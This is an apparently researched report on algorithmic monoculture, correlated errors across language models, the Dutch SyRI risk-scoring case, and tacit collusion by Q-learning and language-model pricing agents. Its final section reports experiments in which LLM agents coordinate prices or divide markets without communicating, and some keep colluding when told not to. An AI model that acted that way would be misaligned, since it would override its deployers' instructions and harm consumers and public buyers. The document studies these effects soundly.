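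### What researchers have found in hiring

An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected change in conditions. In their model, each firm uses either its own private ranking of job candidates or one produced by a common algorithm, and firms that share the algorithm can end up hiring worse candidates overall. The usual worry had been that a shared algorithm would improve decisions in normal times but fail everywhere at once when conditions changed unexpectedly.

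*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and proposes that sharing components makes it worse. In the paper's tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. Sharing foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results that depended heavily on the method of adaptation. The effects were generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could miss people whom every system had failed.

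Real decisions are harder to study, because researchers rarely see the same person's results at several organisations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Some employers shared a model. Many had different models that used the same data, because 12 of the games were common to all positions and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Two city departments would be in a similar position if they trained separate systems on one register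 of residents.

Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if each decision were independent at that rate, about 2 applicants in 10,000 would be rejected for all ten. This comparison is crude because some positions are more selective and some applicants suit fewer jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more universal rejection than chance would produce. They estimate that applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

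In an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the rejections closely matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that correlated rejections are distinctive to algorithmic hiring. However, such studies use invented applicants, who probably differ less in suitability than real ones, and this alone would make rejections look more independent.

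The hiring data also show how proxies can escape notice. The games contained nothing overtly demographic, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the usual US test, which requires a selection rate of at least four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. When they examined positions separately, Black applicants fell below that threshold in about 10.6% of them, with a statistically significant gap.

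It is unclear how often public agencies share vendors. Bommasani and colleagues cite a May 2023 count in which eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from another hiring vendor, HireVue. Those algorithms assess job applicants rather than the residents an agency serves, and two clients of one vendor may use different models. There appears to be no comparable count for systems that allocate city services, and Dedyaev's comparison of deployments does not show how often two departments have the same supplier.

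Sharing an algorithm may do less harm than its critics suppose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm with the same ranking hires the runner-up. They concede that the argument fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. They also note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on one algorithm.

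Fraud flags usually work like the fixed score, since an agency doesn't have to clear someone because another agency has flagged them. Crew hours and patrol hours are more like the fixed number of jobs. Sharing an algorithm would not reduce the total hours available. But a district needs both repairs and patrols, while a job seeker needs only one job. If both systems put H last, the hours it loses go to districts that are already getting enough of the other service.

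### Different language models make similar mistakes

A city might try to diversify by buying language models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

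Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, which is small compared with the agreement among models in general. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even across different companies and architectures. One reason may be that some wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models are more likely to choose them. But Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and knew of no public connection between the two.

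To see how this could affect applicants, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rank real résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, and the simulation did not let employers make further offers to fill empty places.

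The 60% and 42% figures can't serve as ρ in the earlier formula, because they measure agreement on a wrong answer once both models have erred, and ρ depends on how often the models err together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions, with 0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral models. Ten honest copies had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.68, if two systems each wrongly flagged 10% of people, 7.1% of people would be wrongly flagged by both. This correlation comes from forecasting and may not carry over to benefit claims.

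*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 questions. These correlations are based on how far each forecast was from the outcome, so they are not directly comparable with correlations based on whether answers were right or wrong. The models also forecast the same events, and a surprising event gives every reasonable forecaster an error in the same direction. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data.

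Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, but if errors become more alike as accuracy rises, newer models are unlikely to be more diverse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers may overstate diversity, and that auditors should instead measure how similarly the models behave and check whether that similarity predicts actual failures. Two departments could do this by running their models on the same past cases and comparing the errors case by case.

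### SyRI: one risk score for many agencies

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, and for breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court (2020) described the system in detail when it ruled on the legislation behind it. Dutch agencies had already been linking their files for years. In 2005, the Waterproof project compared water consumption with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

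Legislation that took effect in 2014 allowed two or more public bodies to form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply SyRI. Eligible bodies included municipalities, the tax and immigration authorities, the labour inspectorate and the agencies that run social insurance. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, education, pensions and benefits. The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

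The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation, replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and scored them. According to the government, a person or company received points for each risk indicator, and more for rarer ones, and a total above a set cut-off counted as a potential hit. One possible indicator was two people on benefits living together while registered at different addresses. The foundation then restored the identities behind the hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who chose which ones deserved investigation. The minister issued risk reports on those.

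The minister could send a risk report to the bodies that had requested the project, and to police or prosecutors who asked for it, if they needed it for their legal duties. One mistaken report could therefore lead both tax and benefits officials to suspect the same innocent person, even if they never spoke to each other. Officials could not legally use a report as the sole basis for enforcement, but reports could stay in a register for two years. Nobody had to notify the people concerned, who could find out only by asking. The agencies also had to tell the minister what came of each report, and the inspectorate could use this feedback to adjust the risk model.

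By the time of the hearing, the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The civil society groups that sued argued that extra investigations there would find more irregularities and so seem to confirm the districts' reputation, much as extra patrols do in the urn model.

The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. But in February 2020 it ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, so it was hard for people to defend themselves against a report, and the court could not check whether the model was biased against poorer people or those with an immigrant background. The court found a risk of discrimination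 but did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

The court also objected that each agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary for each project, and that no independent body reviewed the combined dataset in advance. It held that the separate checks did not amount to a comprehensive review. The same objection would apply to a city that approved a works system and a patrol system separately.

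The ruling struck down the section of the act that authorised SyRI, along with the detailed rules for applying it, so the agencies lost their legal basis for the common score. They could still share records because the ruling left in place a neighbouring section that lets them exchange data to fight fraud.

### A social score that nobody planned

Officials deliberately built SyRI's links between agencies. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a report from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how something similar might arise without a plan. In its scenario, welfare agencies use AI agents to check claims, pay benefits and investigate fraud, while residents have agents that apply on their behalf.

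The problem starts with one bad assessment. For example, a resident's agent applies for a housing allowance, and the agency's agent uses data that include proxies for ethnicity or poverty to label the resident "high risk" for fraud. Other agencies receive the label without the data or reasoning behind it, and their agents store it as a fact about the person, like an age or an address.

Those agents also make their own assessments. Because they use similar data and scoring rules, they are likely to reach the same verdict, and each agent then treats the others' labels as confirmation of its own. This can be misleading. Suppose that 5% of claimants commit fraud, and that each of two systems flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 10% of the honest ones. About 30% of the people flagged by one system are then fraudulent. If the systems err independently, 77% of the people flagged by both are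 fraudulent. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5 within each group of claimants, the figure is 41%. An official who assumed independence would be confident that a claimant flagged by both had committed fraud, when the claimant was more likely to be honest.

The agencies then direct more checks at people with the label, and perhaps make things easier for everyone else. More checks uncover more irregularities, which seem to justify the label, and busy human supervisors learn to rely on it. Some of the labelled residents tire of document requests and home inspections and stop applying for benefits. The agencies' systems treat the drop in applications as a drop in need, just as a works system might treat a lack of service requests from H, and budgets shrink. People who depend on public programmes can't keep their agents separate from other data about their lives, as wealthier residents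 can. The labels become an implicit social score that nobody decided to create but that affects how the whole government treats a person. Eventually, people lose trust in public institutions and withdraw from them.

Darius and colleagues did not test the scenario with an experiment or a simulation. They call it prospective, say they know of no multi-agent systems yet deployed in welfare, and do not claim that the risks are inevitable. Their evidence comes mainly from simpler systems, especially SyRI, and they sometimes overstate it. For example, they write that living in a particular neighbourhood was enough to raise a person's SyRI score, but the court never saw how the scores worked. It established only that the government had chosen problem districts for its projects.

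They also compare the mutual confirmation to tacit collusion, but no agent in the scenario holds back because of how another might react. The agents have similar data, which is a common cause, and they also pass labels to one another, which is a cross-effect. If the agencies stopped sharing labels, they would no longer mistake one another's verdicts for independent evidence. But their systems would still flag many of the same people until the agencies changed the data or models they had in common.

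## How learning algorithms come to cooperate without communicating

In tacit collusion, each party holds back because of how another would react. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where economists have seen simple learning programs arrive at this behaviour. A study of German petrol stations suggests that something similar may have happened in a real market.

### How Q-learning works

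Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method by which a program learns through trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every action. The cell Q(s, a) holds its current estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s and then choosing the actions it estimates to be best. The program gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward one round away by a discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1, a reward two rounds away by δ², and so on.

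After each round, the program updates only the cell for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the reward from the round, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate.

Suppose a seller's pricing program earns 3 a round by keeping its price high, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Keeping the price high forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. The program's estimate for cutting the price is also 30. It tries a cut and earns 5, but the rival responds by cutting too, and the best estimate in the new state is only 22. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate for cutting becomes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 22), or about 29.5. The program has no model of its rival, but the rival's reaction lowers the value of the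 next state, which lowers the estimate for cutting even though the cut itself earned more than usual.

The program must also explore by sometimes choosing an action at random instead of the one with the highest estimate. Otherwise, it might keep neglecting a better action. Under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, but there is no general guarantee with two learners because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

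### Two programs that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, each for one of two firms with equal costs and similar products. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time. The lowest was a little below the competitive price and the highest a little above the monopoly price. The programs had no information about demand and no way to send messages. Each recorded only its own profit and the two prices from the previous round. Those two prices could combine in 225 ways, so each program had to learn 3,375 values, one for each price it could choose after each combination.

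Both programs started by choosing at random and explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues considered learning complete once neither program's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. With settings in the middle of the range they tried, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

The study measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the programs captured, so 0% is full competition and 100% is full collusion. The average was between 70% and 90% across the whole range of learning rates and exploration speeds, and 85% in the setting studied most closely.

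To find out what was keeping prices high, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response. For example, when both had settled on a price of 1.78, it dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that deviated lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

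After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. The further cut makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as prices drifting back to a stable level.

### When cooperation pays

Game theory gives a simple condition for this kind of cooperation to last. Let C be the reward per round while both parties cooperate, D the reward for one round of deviating while the other still cooperates, and P the reward per round during the punishment that follows. D is larger than C, which is larger than P.

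A party that always cooperates gets C + δC + δ²C + …, which equals C/(1 − δ). A party that deviates gets D once and then P for ever, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP. Rearranging gives δ(D − P) ≥ D − C, and so

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from deviating. The denominator is the payoff in the round of deviation minus the payoff in a round of punishment. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when deviating gains little or the punishment is harsh.

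Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, lists the demand and cost figures needed to calculate the threshold for Calvano's market. Each firm earns about 0.337 a round at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the competitive price, and a firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price earns at most about 0.414. The threshold is (0.414 − 0.337)/(0.414 − 0.223), or about 0.40, which matches Calvano and colleagues' figure.

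The formula assumes that punishment starts in the next round and never ends. If the other party took k rounds to notice a deviation, δᵏ would have to be at least 0.40, so the threshold for δ would rise to 0.63 for a delay of two rounds and 0.83 for five. A shorter punishment also raises the threshold, to about two-thirds if the parties return to cooperation after one round of punishment.

Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishments. While programs are still exploring, one of them will eventually cut its price by chance, and a permanent punishment would then keep both from cooperating again.

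### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Germany's price-disclosure rules let stations follow one another's prices closely, and trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, explained the method in a 2023 article with the same main title.

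The team could not observe which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

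Stations that choose to adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters might help pay for the software. The team estimated with this method that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only for stations that had competitors. If better software raised margins simply by predicting demand well, stations with no local competitor should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted it, while Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes it as almost a third. Where all stations had adopted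 the software, a station also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude. The team never saw the code, so they don't know whether competing stations used the same product, which might have passed information between them. A hand-written rule to match every price cut could also produce the observed responses. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

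According to Frick, margins took a couple of years to rise, and the stations changed prices about once an hour on average. At one round an hour, a million rounds of Q-learning would take 114 years. If the stations' programs did learn to collude, they must have used a faster method or done much of their training beforehand.

### Real coordination or poor learning?

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Two programs might keep their prices high because neither has discovered that a lower price would earn more. In the usual terms, set out in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely missed a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues cite an early example of the problem. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output, which raises prices, but the restriction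 was even larger among programs that punishment could not deter because they had no memory and no concern for the future.

Several researchers have argued that much of the apparent collusion is spurious. Lee writes that work by Abada and Lambin, and by den Boer and colleagues, showed that outcomes can look collusive because the programs explore too little. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a detailed analysis of how Q-learning works, which argues that the method would not easily lead to collusion. It also cites a finding that Q-learning programs don't collude if they explore enough, and notes little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes an extreme case in which two identical programs with no randomness always try the same price at the same time, so neither can learn what happens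 when it undercuts the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) traces some of the cooperation to the learning rule. Suppose two Q-learners can each either cooperate or defect. While both are defecting, each updates its estimate of the reward from defecting almost every round, and the estimate falls because mutual defection yields a low reward. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it stay close to where they were. Eventually, a learner's estimate for defecting drops below its old estimate for cooperating, and it switches to cooperating. If both switch at about the same time, cooperation yields a high reward and they continue. Banchio and Mantegazza call this tendency of the estimates to move together spontaneous coupling. It doesn't require either learner to observe the other. Above a certain rate of exploration, there is no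 steady state in which both learn to cooperate.

Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion. It would not be tacit collusion in the strict sense, because neither program is holding back to avoid a reaction.

Another criticism is that the collusion can come from how the program updates its estimates. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated Q-learners with no memory, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports their evidence that the programs colluded because they updated only the estimate for the action they had just taken. A program that also used economic reasoning to work out what its other prices would have earned could discover the benefit of undercutting without trying it. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists updating only the chosen action's estimate as one of three known ingredients of spurious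 collusion, along with a low rate of exploration and frequent rounds in which both programs take the same action.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that the programs in Asker's study explored mechanically, whereas their own explored at random, and that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their original experiments support this. When their programs had no memory or placed little value on the future, prices fell close to the competitive level. If poor exploration had been keeping prices high, they should have stayed high in those cases too. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, both programs had found exact best responses to each other in about half of the sessions. On average, a program was giving up only 0.2% of the profit it could have made.

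However, a program that responds well to the prices it normally meets may respond badly to unusual ones, and Calvano and colleagues found that their programs very rarely played best responses in every possible state. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found no evidence that its trained programs made credible threats, meaning punishments that are in the punisher's own interest to carry out. The simulations therefore show that learned punishments can deter price cuts, but not that every program with high prices relies on them.

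The distinction between spurious and genuine collusion matters for anyone trying to lower prices. More exploration might end spurious collusion, but genuine collusion might persist until the parties could no longer detect or punish a price cut. Some economists think the distinction matters less than the prices themselves. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that high prices harm consumers, whatever strategy or learning method produced them.

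### Which learners can collude?

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a broad class of learners, called domination-avoiding, ends up setting prices close to competitive levels in a market like Calvano's. Such a learner eventually almost never takes an action that some other single action would have beaten in nearly every round so far.

Suppose two such sellers can charge any whole number from 1 to 10, and the competitive price is 4. If 9 earns more than 10 whatever the rival charges, both sellers eventually stop charging 10. With 10 gone, 8 may earn more than 9 against every remaining price, so both stop charging 9. This continues until only prices near 4 are left. In the market that Nisan and Zerah studied, the remaining prices are all within about two steps of the competitive one.

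The proof still holds for learners with memory, as long as each keeps separate records for only a limited number of situations, such as each pair of prices from the last round. It does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning's estimates include the value of the next state. A Q-learner can keep charging a high price even if a lower one would have earned more in nearly every round, because the lower price reduces earnings in later rounds. Nisan and Zerah see this as the main limitation of their result, since any learner with enough foresight falls outside the class the proof covers.

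The weaker guarantee of no external regret does not rule out high prices. A learner has no external regret if, in the long run, it does as well as any single fixed price would have done against the same rival prices. Nisan and Zerah constructed pairs of such learners that reach arbitrarily high prices when customers must buy from one of the two sellers. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a related result in which only one firm uses a no-regret learner and the other maximises its own revenue. Prices come close to the monopoly level, although neither firm makes a threat.

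Other proofs show that some learners do learn to cooperate. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* reports a 2025 proof for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Q-learners that remember one round converge to the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If one party defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. This closely resembles the pattern in Calvano's market. *Learning to Charge More* gives a lower bound on the probability that Q-learning firms settle on high prices once they stop experimenting. This result covers any number of firms, but the collusion it describes is spurious.

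Frick tested whether more modern methods could learn faster. His programs used soft actor-critic, in which neural networks estimate the value of each price and choose what to charge. Each result also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the program does not have to learn thousands of values separately. Some pairs reached collusion within 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one round an hour. Punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of cases, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of simulations or of the individual cuts tested. Where punishment did not protect the high prices, the best cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so finding it brought a program little reward.

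Firms would probably train their programs before using them against unfamiliar rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that in many experiments the programs can explore without consequences, because researchers judge only where they end up. It calls this exploration a "costless pre-game" and cites evidence that collusion breaks down when trained programs face new opponents.

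Luo and colleagues treated the choice of program as a game in itself. Each firm picks a type of trained program, such as one that cooperates but is easy to exploit, and a rule for how it adapts during use. The programs then play against each other for a limited time. When firms had equal costs, collusion was an equilibrium outcome for all three kinds of learner tested, including Q-learning and language models, so a firm could sensibly choose a program that colludes. For Q-learning, collusion weakened when the programs played fewer rounds or started with pessimistic estimates, set as if the other program would not cooperate.

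### Programs that bid for government contracts

A public agency can also be the victim of learned collusion. In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Tai (2026) simulated two firms that bid repeatedly for a government contract. The lower bid won, and the firms split the contract if they tied. They could bid any multiple of one-sixth from 0 to 1, and supplying the service cost them nothing. In the competitive equilibrium, both would bid one-sixth.

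After 100,000 auctions, two Q-learning programs were bidding about 0.6 on average, so the government paid more than three times the competitive price. The result was consistent across 100 repetitions. Adding a third firm lowered the average bid to about 0.33, which was still twice the competitive level.

In one run, if one firm bid two-thirds and the other undercut it with one-half, the first would bid one-sixth in the next auction. Tai calls this only suggestive evidence of punishment. He did not report a test like Calvano's, which forced a deviation and measured its cost, so some of the collusion may be spurious. He also overstates how thoroughly the programs explored. He divides by 49, the number of states, to get 408 random visits per cell. But each state has seven possible bids, so there are 343 cells, with about 58 visits each.

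Real contracts vary in cost, quality and size, and a firm might lose a lot of money while its program learns. Still, the simulation shows that the agency buying the service could pay more because of collusion that neither bidder planned.

### Conditions that favour learned cooperation

The following conditions apply to cooperation backed by punishment. Two learners that do not meet these conditions may still settle on a harmful pattern through spontaneous coupling, which requires neither memory nor observation.

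- The parties need repeated contact with each other. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the share of the possible extra profit that they captured fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

- Each party must be able to observe the other's actions, or at least their effects, soon enough to respond. As the formula shows, delays raise the patience required. Observation need not be perfect, since Lee cites later work by Calvano's team that found similar results when firms could monitor each other only imperfectly.

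- The learners need some memory, because a program with no record of the last round cannot punish anyone. Without memory, Calvano's programs made only slightly more than the coarse set of available prices would explain.

- They also need patience. In Calvano's market, lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, of which up to 12 points could come from the coarse prices. The length of a round matters here. Frick calculates that a δ of 0.99 for every half hour amounts to about 10⁻⁷⁷ over a year, so a program that looks patient from round to round may give next year almost no weight.

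- Cooperation is easier with few parties. Calvano's profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four, and a third bidder nearly halved the bids in Tai's auctions. More exploration brought the figure for three firms back up to about 75%, so part of the fall came from having a larger table to learn.

- Similar learners in similar positions probably find cooperation easier, but the evidence is mixed. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, Calvano's programs still captured 71% of the possible gain. Luo and colleagues found that unequal costs greatly reduced collusion once firms could choose their programs strategically. In Lee's experiments with language models, mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce it.

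## What language-model agents do in the same experiments

Calvano's Q-learning programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. Agents built on large language models can reach high prices in the same market within a few dozen rounds.

In most of these experiments, the model does not change during the game. Each round, it receives a prompt containing its instructions and a table of recent prices and profits. It replies with a price and usually a short note about its plans, which goes into the next prompt. Anything the agent learns during the game has to come from these prompts. Lee gave each agent the last 20 rounds, plus a plan and an "insight" of at most 40 words each.

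A Q-learning program's estimates can reflect a punishment only after it has received one, while a language model can consider a rival's reaction in the first round. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that a language model's training text also includes textbook accounts of competition among a few sellers. The model may therefore produce a strategy that it has never tried.

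In 2024, Fish and colleagues put agents based on GPT-4 into Calvano's two-firm market for 300 rounds and instructed them to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee, prices rose above the competitive level even though the agents exchanged no messages and their prompts did not mention coordination. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the prompts affected how far prices rose.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the effect of optimising agents' prompts for profit. The resulting prompts told agents to keep a steady discount relative to their rivals and to avoid ties. Agents with these prompts set more stable prices, even in markets not used in the optimisation. A firm that tuned its prompt only for profit could therefore unintentionally produce instructions for tacit coordination.

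It is unclear how well a deployer can prevent this by telling an agent not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when told not to. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini did respond to such an instruction.

### Coordination with and without messages

Agents can also coordinate by dividing a market. Lee describes an experiment from 2024 in which Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to run two firms. Each firm chose how much to make of two products, and each could make a different one more cheaply. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product the other made more cheaply. Some specialisation would make sense under competition too, but a firm with a product to itself can restrict output and charge more.

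Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, did allow messages in their pricing experiment. Three sellers with a cost of 10 per unit set prices for ten rounds, and each could broadcast a message to the others every round. The seller with the lowest price won the sale. They ran the game five times with each of three prompts, and counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards or the winning price stayed at 15 or more.

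One run was collusive with the basic prompt, none with added advice to value long-term returns, and three with both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona for the sellers. These counts are too small to conclude much about the effect of the prompts. Even if the persona made no difference, a split as uneven as none and three would occur by chance about one time in six.

The sellers could announce their intentions, so the result isn't tacit collusion in the strict sense, though Huang and colleagues call it that because no prompt mentioned raising prices together. The experiment also didn't test whether the other sellers would punish a seller for undercutting them.

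### How differences between agents affect prices

Two agencies are unlikely to run identical agents, so it matters whether coordination depends on similarity. Keppo and colleagues start from the formula for the patience that cooperation requires. As before, C is the reward from cooperating, D the reward from deviating and P the reward during punishment. If ρ is the probability that the other party detects a deviation, the condition becomes

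δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − P)).

If the partner detects every deviation, this formula reduces to the earlier one, and the threshold in Calvano's market is about 0.40. The threshold rises to 0.57 if the partner detects half of all deviations, and to 0.87 if it detects one in ten. Cheating is therefore more attractive to an agent whose partner has poor data.

To test this, Keppo and colleagues used agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two agents played for up to 1,000 rounds without exchanging messages, in ten runs for each condition. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two patient agents, whose prompts set δ at 0.95, settled at 1.80 on average, and two impatient agents, with δ at 0, settled at 1.47. A patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at 1.62. When only one of two patient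 agents could see the other's past prices, they settled at 1.58.

Both differences brought prices down, as the theory predicts, but not all the way to the competitive level. Fear of punishment can't explain why the impatient agent's price stayed high, since its instructions gave the future no weight. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the impatient agent charged about 1.60 while its partner charged about 1.65. It would have earned slightly more at about 1.55, according to the market's demand formula, so some of the excess was probably imprecise pricing.

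A language-model agent and a Q-learning program did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion one barely lowered the price, to 1.78. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, and they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Prices were 2.00 with three patient agents, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, which they report as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. But they compare all three prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to 1.33 for four in Lee's version of the same market. Compared with the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% too high. Collusion weakened with more than three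 sellers, and the five agents never settled, but their prices were not close to competitive.

Lee compared models from different companies. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the firms captured in the last 50 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

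| Models running the four firms | Share of possible extra profit | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
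| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT firms earned low profits because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because the firms competed. Buyers and sellers were both worse off than under a cartel (a group of firms that act together as a monopolist would).

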